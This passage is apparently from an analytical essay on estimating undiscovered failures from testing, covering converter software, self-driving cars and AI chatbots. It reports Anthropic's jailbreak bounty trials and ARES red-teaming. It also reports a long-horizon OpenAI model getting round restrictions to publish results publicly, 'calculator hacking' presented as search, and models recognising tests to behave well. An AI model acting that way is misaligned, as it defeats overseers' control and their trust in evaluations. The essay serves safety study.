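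A claim that testing has reached a plateau should therefore name the method and what it covered. In *After Cheap Discovery*, Sistany (2026) recommends this for the share of known vulnerabilities that a company has repaired before a release. Sistany wants each such figure published with the scan's settings and scope, because a company can improve it by narrowing the scan or retiring a tool. Either change would also flatten a discovery curve.

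### Retesting with the tester that guided the repair

The problem is harder to see when developers use one tester's results to repair a system and then check the repair with the same tester. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *ARES* with a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B. They also tested its *reward model*, a second model that scores answers during training. If the reward model scores a harmful answer highly, training can teach the language model to produce more like it.

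ARES uses one language model to test another. The tester builds each harmful request from a topic, a role for the person asking, a task and a pretext that makes the request seem legitimate. When a request succeeds, the tester uses its components more often. An automated judge rates the tested model's answers for harm. In the first round, the tester produced 4,000 samples and found weaknesses at a rate of 63.5%. Liang and colleagues used the results to retrain the reward model, then used the repaired reward model to retrain the tested model. In a second round, the rate was 4.3%.

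They write that the fall proves the repair effective in "eliminating the vast majority of discoverable vulnerabilities". The result supports a narrower claim, that the language model had not just memorised the old requests, because the tester generated new ones in the second round. The share of safe answers also rose on two public collections of harmful requests, from 75% before the safety training to 95% on HarmBench and from 79% to 97% on StrongReject. Wrongful refusals on a set of harmless requests rose only from 7% to 10%, so the model was not simply refusing everything.

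But 63.5% and 4.3% measure how often attempts succeed, not how many kinds of failure exist. If one kind accounted for 59.2 of the original 63.5 percentage points, repairing it alone would produce the whole fall and leave every other kind in place. The repair was probably broader than that, given the results on the other test sets, but the two rates cannot show by how much.

The rounds do not qualify as two passes of the removal method, which requires the first pass to remove what it catches and leave everything else unchanged. Retraining, by design, also changes how the model responds to requests that nobody has tried. It may remove failures that the tester never found, and it may add new ones.

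The second round also drew on the catalogue of components used to build the training examples. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this catalogue produces single written requests, so it may miss rare cases, long conversations and failures that involve images. They did not design their method to defend against the strings of odd characters that some attackers append to requests, and they leave tool use and interactions between several AI systems to future work. Neither round could find a failure that needs a long conversation, so the fall from 63.5% to 4.3% would have been the same whether the repair cured such failures or made them worse.

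The judge creates a further blind spot, because any harmful answer it misses counts as safe both before and after the repair. Liang and colleagues checked the judge on 100 randomly chosen samples from the discovery phase. Three human reviewers agreed with every answer it had labelled safe and with 96% of those it had labelled unsafe. This is good evidence that the judge's errors did not produce the large fall, but weaker evidence about the few failures left afterwards. If the judge had labelled 40 of the 100 answers safe, for example, finding no mistakes among them would still be compatible with an error rate of up to about 7%, more than the 4.3% failure rate found in the second round.

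Liang and colleagues say the remaining failures differ from the earlier ones and often involve complex reasoning or requests whose harmfulness is debatable. They argue that training these failures away would make the model refuse too many legitimate requests. That may justify no longer repairing the failures this tester still finds, but it doesn't give grounds to expect that a tester with a different catalogue would find equally few.

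## From test conditions to harm in use

After release, users choose the inputs, rarely in the same proportions as the testers. The missing mass measured in testing limits how often users will meet undiscovered failures only if someone can estimate how much their use differs from the tests.

### How much likelier a failure can be in use

Suppose that no undiscovered kind of failure is more than *W* times as likely in use as in testing. With *pᵢ* again for the probability of kind *i* in a test and *qᵢ* for its probability in a single use, *qᵢ* ≤ *Wpᵢ* for every such kind, and adding up over all of them gives

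Σ *qᵢ* ≤ *W* Σ *pᵢ*

The sum on the right is the missing mass under test, which is about 0.08% for the converter. If *W* is 10, at most about 0.8% of uses will produce an undiscovered kind of failure. Any sampling error in the 0.08% also grows tenfold.

The team might get a *W* of 10 from what it knows about its customers. Suppose Arabic contracts make up 2% of the archive and 20% of the documents that customers convert, and the contracts in the archive are otherwise typical. A failure that occurs only in Arabic contracts is then ten times as likely in use as in testing. A failure that occurs only in other documents is 0.82 times as likely.

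The team can replace the bound with an estimate if it knows which documents produced the eight singletons. Each singleton from an Arabic contract counts as 10, and each of the others counts as 0.82. If two of the eight came from Arabic contracts, the weighted total is about 25, and the estimated chance of a new failure in use is 0.25%. That estimate depends heavily on those two documents, and with three Arabic singletons it would have been 0.34%.

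Both calculations go wrong if failures depend on a feature the team didn't consider. If the Arabic contracts in the archive are ten pages long and the customers' are 900, a failure that needs a very long document may be thousands of times as likely in use as in the archive. A failure that occurs in one archive document in a million and one customer document in fifty requires a *W* of 20,000. The bound is then 1,600%, which is uninformative because a failure rate can't exceed 100%.

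If testing never produces a situation, no value of *W* is large enough. For example, tests that never convert two files at the same moment can't reveal that the converter mixes them up. Only knowledge from outside the tests can set an upper limit on how often this failure occurs. If 5% of conversions overlap with another, up to 5% could fail this way, however flat the discovery curve is.

### Scale and severity

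At a million documents a day, the 800 expected encounters with undiscovered failures could rise to 8,000 if *W* is 10. Whether either number is tolerable depends on how much harm each failure causes, which is *hᵢ* in the residual-risk sum Σ *qᵢhᵢ*.

Suppose nearly all the undiscovered failures spoil the layout of a page, which costs a customer one dollar to fix. One other kind of failure sends a confidential contract to the opposing party. It occurs once in 100 million uses and costs ten million dollars.

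| Undiscovered failures | Chance per use | Loss each time | Expected loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoiled layouts | 0.08% | $1 | $800 |
| Contract sent to the opposing party | 0.000001% | $10 million | $100,000 |

The misdirected contract accounts for more than 99% of the expected loss. It has about one chance in 10,000 of appearing in the team's 10,000 tests, and it increases the missing mass by only one part in 80,000. If the team found and repaired every layout failure, the discovery curve would look complete, but the expected loss would fall by less than 1%.

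The team could try to cover such cases by assuming the worst about every undiscovered failure. If each of 800 daily encounters cost ten million dollars, the total would be eight billion dollars a day, which is too high to guide any decision. To set a useful limit, the team would need a separate estimate for severe failures, which is hard to get from testing because severe failures usually have the fewest observations.

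In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, compares this to estimating lottery payouts from a sample of tickets. He points out that a million Powerball tickets have roughly even odds of including a single $50,000 prize, but will probably not include a million-dollar prize or the grand prize. Each ticket has about a 1 in 292 million chance of winning the grand prize, so a million tickets have about a 0.3% chance of including it. He calls severe car crashes "an inverse lottery winner", rare per mile but far too harmful to leave out.

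### Testing with real users

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas propose collecting reports from beta testers, which makes *W* equal to one if the testers are a random sample of future customers. Very long contracts and overlapping conversions then occur as often in testing as in customers' work, including combinations that nobody on the team would have thought to generate.

Volunteers are seldom a random sample, though. If law firms in Cairo make up 2% of the beta testers and 20% of the customers, they are again underrepresented by a factor of ten. Users also have to notice a failure before they can report it. A customer will probably report a crash, but may never discover that the converter swapped two columns of figures, so the silent failures that do the most damage may be missing from the reports.

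Sampling real users doesn't account for how severe a failure is. A beta test with 10,000 reports is still unlikely to include the misdirected contract, and if it does, a real client suffers the loss. A company may accept that risk for a document converter, but sampling real use of a car means driving on public roads among people who never agreed to take part.

### Unknown hazards on the road

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers dangers that arise even when nothing in the vehicle has broken. For example, a camera can work as designed and still miss a pedestrian against a low sun. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour, as Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) explain in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*. Developers must explicitly evaluate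 the known hazardous scenarios and show "with sufficient confidence" that the residual risk from the unknown ones meets criteria set in advance.

A diagram in the standard draws each group of scenarios as an area whose size represents the number of scenarios. Reichenbächer and colleagues note that the standard rules out reading a shrinking area of unknown hazards as a shrinking risk. An argument about risk must also cover how likely the scenarios are and how severe the resulting harm is. A developer who follows the standard therefore cannot infer a low risk of harm just from the claim that few unknown failures remain.

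The standard defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, a definition it takes from ISO 26262, an older standard for faults in vehicle electronics. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, observe that carmakers using ISO 26262 usually check that no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk, and that the standard doesn't explicitly require them to calculate the total risk. The total matters when there are many rare hazards, because a thousand hazards that each carry one hundredth of the tolerable total add up to ten times that total. UL 4600, a standard written for autonomous vehicles, recommends adding the risks together.

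How to measure what remains is less clear. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, found that ISO 21448 offers 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but no way to determine the number of hazardous scenarios or their probability. They also reviewed 159 articles on generating driving scenarios for tests and concluded that existing techniques did not meet the standard's requirements. One requirement is that the scenarios cover all the conditions in which the car is meant to drive, but the standard has no metric for this coverage.

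Even complete coverage of a list of scenarios would leave the risk unknown. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, explain that coverage shows which parts of the range of possible inputs a tester has tried, but can't be converted into a probability of crashing. They add that difficult scenarios may mostly reveal what they call "5,000-year bugs", after Adams's study of IBM software. Each of these faults causes a failure about once in 5,000 years of use, so fixing a thousand of them prevents only as many failures as fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

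Scenario tests can still produce a risk estimate if the tester knows how often each scenario occurs in traffic. The tester multiplies the failure rate in each scenario by the scenario's frequency and adds the results, much as the converter team weights its singletons. Reichenbächer and colleagues want to get these frequencies from sensors in customers' cars, because they doubt that isolated roadside observation can represent traffic well enough.

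Estimating exposure requires knowing how often conditions occur together, not just how often each occurs. Suppose a low sun affects 1% of driving and a child crosses the road in 1% of driving. If the two are independent, they coincide in 0.01% of driving. If children walk to school at sunrise, the true figure might be 0.1%, and an engineer who assumed independence would understate the exposure tenfold. ISO 21448 requires developers to take such dependence into account.

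### When rare hazards are too many to find

Most developers of autonomous vehicles reduce unknown hazards by test driving and fixing each new problem they find. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman argues that this cycle may never reach acceptable safety if surprises are heavy-tailed, meaning that a very large number of very rare situations together make up a substantial share of the risk.

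The table compares two invented worlds in which a car meets a hazardous surprise every 100,000 miles on average when testing begins. In both, developers fix each problem perfectly the first time it occurs.

| Test miles driven | Miles between surprises: 1,000 situations, each once per 100 million miles | Miles between surprises: 100,000 situations, each once per 10 billion miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
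| 100 million | 272,000 | 101,000 |
| 1 billion | about 2 billion | 111,000 |

A billion miles of testing almost eliminates the surprises in the first world. In the second, it reveals about 9,500 situations but leaves the car hardly any safer. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, conclude that discovering enough of the unknown hazards may be economically infeasible, even if all the evidence from known hazards suggests that the car is safe enough.

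Even with a heavy tail, a developer can measure the total rate of surprises by dividing their number by the miles driven. In both worlds, a new surprise initially occurs about every 100,000 miles. But a small fleet that drives 10,000 miles a month would encounter only about one in ten months, and its engineers might call that a plateau. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, the car would be at least as safe as they are only if no more than one surprise in a thousand was fatal.

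Koopman's evidence for a heavy tail is a set of examples and the industry's failure to catch all the rare cases after spending tens of billions of dollars. In one example, a perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction zones. The examples show that there are many kinds of surprise, but they do not measure how the frequencies are distributed, so they cannot show which column of the table is closer to reality.

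Harm in use also depends on how widely a repair applies. Koopman and Widen describe a case in which another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, struck her and stopped, then lost track of her and dragged her as it pulled to the side of the road. The company tried to present this as an unforeseeable freak event. Koopman and Widen find it highly problematic to move a vehicle without first locating the person it has just hit. The exact sequence may never happen again, but it belongs to a much larger class of failures to locate an injured person before moving, and one repair could cover every case in that class.

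If repairs apply that widely, a manageable number of them may cover thousands of rare situations, and the tail is less of an obstacle than the second column suggests. But a repair may fail even in the situation that prompted it. Koopman cites a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses.

A developer can also try to make surprises less harmful without discovering them first. Robotaxi companies employ remote assistants who help when a car cannot determine what to do. This lowers *hᵢ* in the harm formula for situations that nobody has identified. It works only if the car detects that it needs help, and Koopman warns that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in these situations.

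A robotaxi can do harm by stopping to wait for help. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency work, according to Koopman and Widen, though nobody had definitively shown that any of them injured a person. A power cut could leave hundreds of cars needing help at once when there are only enough assistants for a few. Multiplying the harm of one stopped car by the number of cars would then understate the total.

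### Setting a distance to drive

A developer can measure how often the car behaves dangerously, whatever the cause, instead of counting hazards. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through an example from ISO 21448 for automatic emergency braking, where the danger is that the car brakes for no reason and is hit from behind.

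The developer first sets an acceptable rate *A*, based on how often human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If dangerous events occur independently at a constant rate per kilometre, a car with rate *A* has probability *e*^(−*Aτ*) of driving a distance *τ* without one. Setting this probability to α, the accepted risk of passing an unsafe car, gives the required distance:

*τ* = −ln(α)/*A*

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and *τ* is about 3/*A*. If human drivers caused one such collision every two million kilometres, the developer would have to drive six million kilometres without any unjustified braking. If one occurs, the car fails the test. Depending on how severe the event could have been, the developer may have to modify the car and start again from zero.

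This test provides much more direct evidence about harm than a discovery curve. It covers both known and unknown causes and weights each by how often it occurs on the test routes. The developer chooses the dangerous behaviour in advance, so a trivial fault does not count as much as a serious one. The result still depends on the routes, since six million kilometres on dry motorways would provide little evidence about driving in snow.

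The required distance falls if most unjustified braking is harmless. Suppose another car is close behind in one case out of five, and half of those drivers cannot stop in time. Only one unjustified braking event in ten then leads to a collision, so the acceptable rate of such braking is ten times higher and the distance falls to 600,000 kilometres. Betschinske and colleagues caution that these probabilities can depend on the system. If the car brakes wrongly mainly in dense traffic, another car will be close behind more often than one time in five.

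For higher levels of automation, they conclude that the same derivation requires infeasible test distances. If the benchmark is one fatal crash per 100 million miles, the formula requires about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A draft technical specification, ISO/TS 5083, suggests that cars that drive themselves under limited conditions need about as much road testing as current assistance systems, but the formula doesn't support that.

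Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce the distance, including simulation, scenario tests and routes chosen to produce more relevant events. They judged that all ten had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace driving on real roads. They acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement. Continental, which supplies carmakers, funded the work, but a company that wanted to save on road tests would have little reason to favour that conclusion.

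### Replaying real conversations

Developers of AI chatbots can sample real use more easily because they can replay past conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes recent conversations with an older model and has the new model rewrite the older model's replies without seeing them. Other models then grade the new replies for misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave in use, and OpenAI can check it after release by grading real replies the same way.

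OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, the forecast would typically have been about 7 or 15. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and an observed rate of 35.2. The misbehaviour was about 21 times as likely in use as in the simulation, so a safety argument with a *W* of 10 would have failed for it.

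The researchers traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They replayed conversations from GPT-5.4's own release with GPT-5.4 and compared the results with the forecast made from older conversations. The change in conversations alone would have caused an error of at most about 2.5. This is a rare measurement of something close to *W*, and it is encouragingly small. But it covers only 20 known kinds of misbehaviour and two fairly similar releases, while the bound requires a *W* that also holds for kinds nobody has seen. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a large change in what models can do.

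Overall, the simulation was about as accurate as a simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the model before it. The simulation did better on 11 of 20 kinds of misbehavior, but its average error was no lower on the measure the researchers had chosen beforehand. It was more useful for rates that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, where it came closer on 8 of 11. OpenAI revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results, so they were not entirely predictions made in advance.

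The conversations represent only part of the use. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, programmers' direct access to the models, the coding product Codex, temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file. They also included only people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A failure that depends on an attached file cannot appear in this sample, so no finite *W* covers it.

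Public data can be used instead, though the predictions are less accurate. When the researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, their predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. OpenAI reports elsewhere that 95% of the WildChat predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For known kinds of misbehaviour, somewhat outdated test conversations often give the right order of magnitude.

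According to OpenAI, the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A new kind of misbehaviour has to be more common than that to be noticed. For the check after GPT-5.4's release, the researchers assumed that their audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 sampled replies, and that there were at most ten new kinds. The audit found no new kinds, which on those assumptions rules out only kinds that occur more than about once in 35,000 replies.

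On a service with 100 million replies a day, a single kind of failure just below that threshold would occur about 2,900 times a day. For the rarest failures, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations likely to cause trouble and then correcting for the skewed sample, as the converter team does with its weights. They add that this would still miss failures that arise from new abilities if the model has no occasion to use those abilities in the old conversations.

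The forecasts also give rates per 100,000 replies, which do not show how severe a failure is. Calculator hacking had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour that OpenAI tracked, but it probably does little harm to most users. A much rarer reply that helps someone commit violence could do far more.

### Failures that need a long session

New abilities caused failures of this sort inside OpenAI in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods, which had disproved a conjecture in geometry. During limited, monitored use by employees, it behaved in unwanted ways that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed. In one case, it worked around its restrictions and published its results in a public code repository, despite instructions to post them only to an internal channel.

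Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, while this one often kept trying. Some of its actions looked acceptable individually but added up to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long sessions.

Session length is part of the test distribution. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an unwanted action at each step. At least one such action will occur in about 0.1% of ten-step tests and about 63% of 10,000-step sessions, so *W* is about 630 per session. If the model misbehaves only after it has forgotten an instruction from hours earlier, the short test cannot show the failure, and *W* has no limit. OpenAI's replay method has the same weakness in its usual form, because it simulates a single reply.

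OpenAI paused access to the model, built new evaluations from the failures it had seen, trained the model to keep following instructions for longer and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

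The replay tested the safeguards on failures that OpenAI already knew about, so it provides little evidence about others. The episode shows that a developer with extensive evaluations can miss serious failures when the way people use a model changes, and that a small group of users can reveal them before a wider release. It doesn't show that a plateau misled anyone, because OpenAI gives no failure rates and doesn't say whether its evaluations had stopped finding new problems before employees began using the model.

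## Attackers and systems that behave differently under test

OpenAI's employees came across those failures while trying to get work done. An attacker looks for failures deliberately, and once she finds an input that causes one, she can send it repeatedly. No useful value of *W* covers this case, because the only input she sends may be one that random testing would almost never produce.

### How many attempts an attack takes

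Suppose a chatbot has a filter against dangerous requests, and one dangerous request in a million, drawn at random, gets past it in a way that no tester has seen. The missing mass is then one in a million. If an attacker also drew her requests at random, her chance of at least one success in *N* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

where *p* is one in a million.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
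|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 5 million | 99.3% |

A script can easily send five million requests, so even if the missing mass is only one in a million, an attacker will almost certainly trigger a failure. She needs only one success. If the same wording works on her next thousand requests, her success rate rises from one in a million to nearly 100%.

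Few attackers choose requests at random. They may need far fewer attempts than the table suggests if they learn from each refusal, or may never succeed if they keep varying a hopeless idea. The developer therefore needs to know how much time, money and skill it takes to find the first attack that works, which a failure rate per random request does not measure.

The developer can also limit the attempts by closing attackers' accounts. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding and a 1 in 100 chance of getting the attacker's account closed. Her chance of succeeding before she loses the account is 0.0001/(0.0001 + 0.01), or about 1%. If she can open 100 accounts, her chance of succeeding with at least one of them is about 63%.

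### Two trials of one kind of filter

Anthropic has published unusually detailed results on how much effort it takes to attack a filter. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model so that it answers questions it should refuse, and a *universal* jailbreak works on nearly every question in a field. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, because it expects an amateur trying to make a weapon would need reliable answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. Its Constitutional Classifiers are language models that monitor a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block dangerous exchanges. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

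*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial, a closed bounty programme in which participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for up to $15,000 per report. An answer passed if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gave. None of the 113 reports contained passing answers to all ten questions.

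The second trial was open to the public for a week in February 2025. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did so on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline.

| | Closed bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | two months | one week |
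| Participants | 405 invited, about 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | 3,700 |
| Questions | ten, on four types of weapon | eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | mostly one retry, after learning which answers had passed | an automated grader they could use repeatedly |
| Participants with a universal jailbreak | 0 | 1 |

The second result does not refute the first, because Anthropic had changed too much between the two tests. The closed trial tested a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. Anthropic then built a version that needed less compute and raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, and the public challenge probably used something close to it. The public challenge also used different questions and gave participants much faster feedback.

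Even if both systems had been equally hard to break, the results would be compatible. At a rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, 4,720 hours of testing would produce none about 28% of the time. The closed trial was therefore only weak evidence that no universal jailbreak existed.

That calculation treats every hour as equally likely to produce a success, but the public challenge suggests otherwise. All four successes came in the last two of its seven days, which would happen less than 1% of the time if successes were equally likely on each day. The prize money Anthropic announced on the third day may have brought in extra effort, but the successful participants also needed time. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that each of them spent at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Five days without a success were therefore roughly what one should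 have expected from people who had not yet spent that long.

For the same reason, the total hours can be misleading. Spread over 339 people, 3,700 hours is about 11 each, a third of the time the fastest successful participant needed. Most of the challenge therefore tested what people can do in a day or two. The same total from 74 people working 50 hours each would have tested longer efforts.

The number of messages is an even worse measure. Participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the chatbot, but Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an expert who chooses each request based on the last reply has run one trial, however many requests she sends. On that view, the challenge consisted of at most 339 trials.

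The number of failures found also depends on how a failure is defined. All 339 participants got past the filter on the first question, so a tester who counted each dangerous answer as a failure would have recorded hundreds, while one who counted only universal jailbreaks would have recorded one.

Sharma and colleagues also left a failure out of the closed trial's tally. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but they traced it to a mistake in the surrounding software, which let through up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) after the filter had flagged an answer. Leaving it out makes sense in a study of the classifiers, but it would have been just as useful to an attacker, and the researchers rightly concluded that testers should attack the surrounding software as well.

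### How later versions fared

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four later systems. It counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the attack gets passing answers to more than five of eight questions.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
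| One filter that reads both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Cheap first filter, stronger second filter | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the first. If each discovery were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in 20. It is much less certain that the production version is better than the two systems before it. At their rate, its 198,000 queries would have produced 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding one is not unusual. Comparisons across the table are also rough, because the filters guarded different models and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments partway through.

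Discovery times did not rise steadily from one system to the next. The four universal attacks on the first system took an average of 27 hours to find, and the only one on the second took 100. But high-risk vulnerabilities took an average of 33 hours in the third system, and the only one in the production version took 30. Cunningham and colleagues note that 30 hours is the highest minimum discovery time of any system they tested. That comparison favours systems with few discoveries, because the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually take less time than a single discovery.

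The third system is the clearest warning. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries. Expert testers outside the programme did find some, but they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort. The production version had yielded no universal jailbreak by January 2026, after about a third as many queries. Like the expert testers, government testers developed a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. It evaded Anthropic's usual detection, and the company says it did more than patch that one attack.

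### What a higher cost is worth

The trials are still some evidence of safety. Before Anthropic added these filters, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak. Now a skilled person needs about a working week to find one, and often fails. An amateur with a few evenings to spare will very probably fail. The trials support this directly, because they included many people with more skill and time.

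A real attacker may need even more than 50 hours. She has no grader to tell her which answers are right, so she can check an answer only by following it. Anthropic can also update its filters during an attack, though it chose not to during the public challenge. A successful jailbreak can also make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues gave the model a test of graduate-level science using two attacks, its score fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other.

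However, few chatbots had such filters when the trials took place, and Anthropic expects attackers to get better at beating them. How hard the filters are to beat also depends on what the attacker wants to know. In the closed trial, only four reports contained an answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained an answer to the easiest. Participants earned their money once an answer had half the detail of an unfiltered one, so they had little reason to look for anything stronger.

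The biggest weakness in the argument is that only the first attacker has to do the work of finding a jailbreak. If she spends 50 hours finding one and publishes it, the next person needs only a few minutes to use it. To encourage attackers to report jailbreaks to it instead, Anthropic offers bounties of up to $26,000, which it calculates as $520 an hour for a 50-hour search. It also pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 says the company knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak since May 2025. It had learned of some privately, from the bounty programme and outside testers, and took longer to fix them than it had hoped.

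The silence on public forums is decent evidence that amateurs could not easily get a working jailbreak, but it is weaker evidence about jailbreaks kept private. Anthropic admits that it cannot tell whether its informants found nothing because nothing existed or because they never got into the right places. It also observes that many known jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses, so a repair may stop some undiscovered attacks, which is a reasonable hope for attacks on the filter itself.

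### Traffic that never reached the filter

An attacker can also bypass the filter. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to Anthropic's models and rate the answers. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August 2026. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have blocked.

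Anthropic later had a model search all 133 million exchanges for harmful biological content. Staff read the flagged conversations that did not come from its own teams or from deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The gap may therefore have done no harm, but the thousands of hours people spent attacking the filter could not have revealed it, because the filter was on in the system they attacked.

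Contrary to the convergence heuristic, Anthropic concluded from the discovery that other unknown gaps of this kind were now more likely. It also raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". This seems logical to me, because the February report had not considered those platforms as a source of risk.

### When the system can recognise a test

The contractor platforms show that a system can behave differently depending on where a request comes from. A system can also behave differently in testing than in use, even if nobody intends it. Suppose a programmer, to save time, made the document converter skip its upload step on any computer whose name begins with "test". If the upload step sends some files to the wrong customer, no number of tests on those computers will reveal it.

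In the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. They warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. Finding no dangerous behaviour in such tests is not, by itself, evidence of low risk.

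The effect on a failure count depends on how many tests the model recognises. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real uses, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and never mistakes real use for a test.

| Share of tests recognised | Failures expected in 10,000 tests | Failures expected in 10,000 real uses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 1 | 100 |
| All | 0 | 100 |

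More testing still helps if the model recognises 99% of tests. If it passes all of those but fails 1% of the tests it doesn't recognise, 100,000 tests would produce about ten failures, and a developer who knew what share it recognised could multiply the observed failure rate by 100 to estimate the true rate. If the model recognises every test, more tests of the same sort only show again that it behaves well when it knows it is being tested.

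Between these extremes, a formula that Kaur applies to test prompts written from shared templates gives a rough idea of what repetition is worth. If the results of any two tests have correlation *ρ*, then *n* tests carry about as much information as

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 tests are worth about ten, and no number of tests is worth more than that. With a correlation of one, they are worth a single test. A run without failures cannot reveal which case applies, because identical results give no way to estimate the correlation.

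Using several kinds of test does not necessarily solve the problem. Kaur argues that if a model follows one strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, that strategy limits what all the tests together can show. The results of a set of standard questions, an automated attack and a week with an expert would then all depend on whether the model noticed it was being tested, so they would not be independent evidence.

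It is hard to measure how often a model recognises a test. A researcher can count how often it writes that it suspects one, but this count is only a minimum, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. She can also ask the model to sort tests from real conversations. A high score would show that it can tell them apart when asked, but not that it does so unprompted or behaves differently as a result. Recognition affects the estimate only if it changes the model's behaviour.

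Kaur measured whether test prompts differ from real requests. Prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests, were more than three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 requests from real users, so a model could use the difference to recognise a test. The comparison did not examine any model's behaviour. The real requests also came from ordinary use, so the test prompts may still resemble what attackers send.

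Some tests may also be in a model's training data. The Next Web reports that when Anthropic had one of its models review a draft of the August risk report, the model wrote in its criticisms that some evaluations had leaked into training data, and Anthropic called the criticisms fair. A model can get a good result on a leaked test because it was trained on the questions, even if it does not recognize that it is being tested.

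Recognition can also undermine the obvious way to check a test, which is to try it on a model known to have the dangerous ability. The test might expose that model nine times out of ten, but Kaur notes that this rate is too high for a new model that recognises the test and holds back. A clean result on the new model is then weaker evidence that it lacks the ability.

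## How strongly a plateau supports the claim

A clean test result is good evidence that a problem is absent only if the test would probably have detected the problem. Testers can judge a plateau the same way, by asking how likely it would be under each plausible explanation.

### One new failure in 1,000 tests

The converter team's last 1,000 tests revealed one new kind of failure. If the missing mass *M* hardly changed during those tests, the number of discoveries roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = 1,000*M*. The chance of at most one discovery is then

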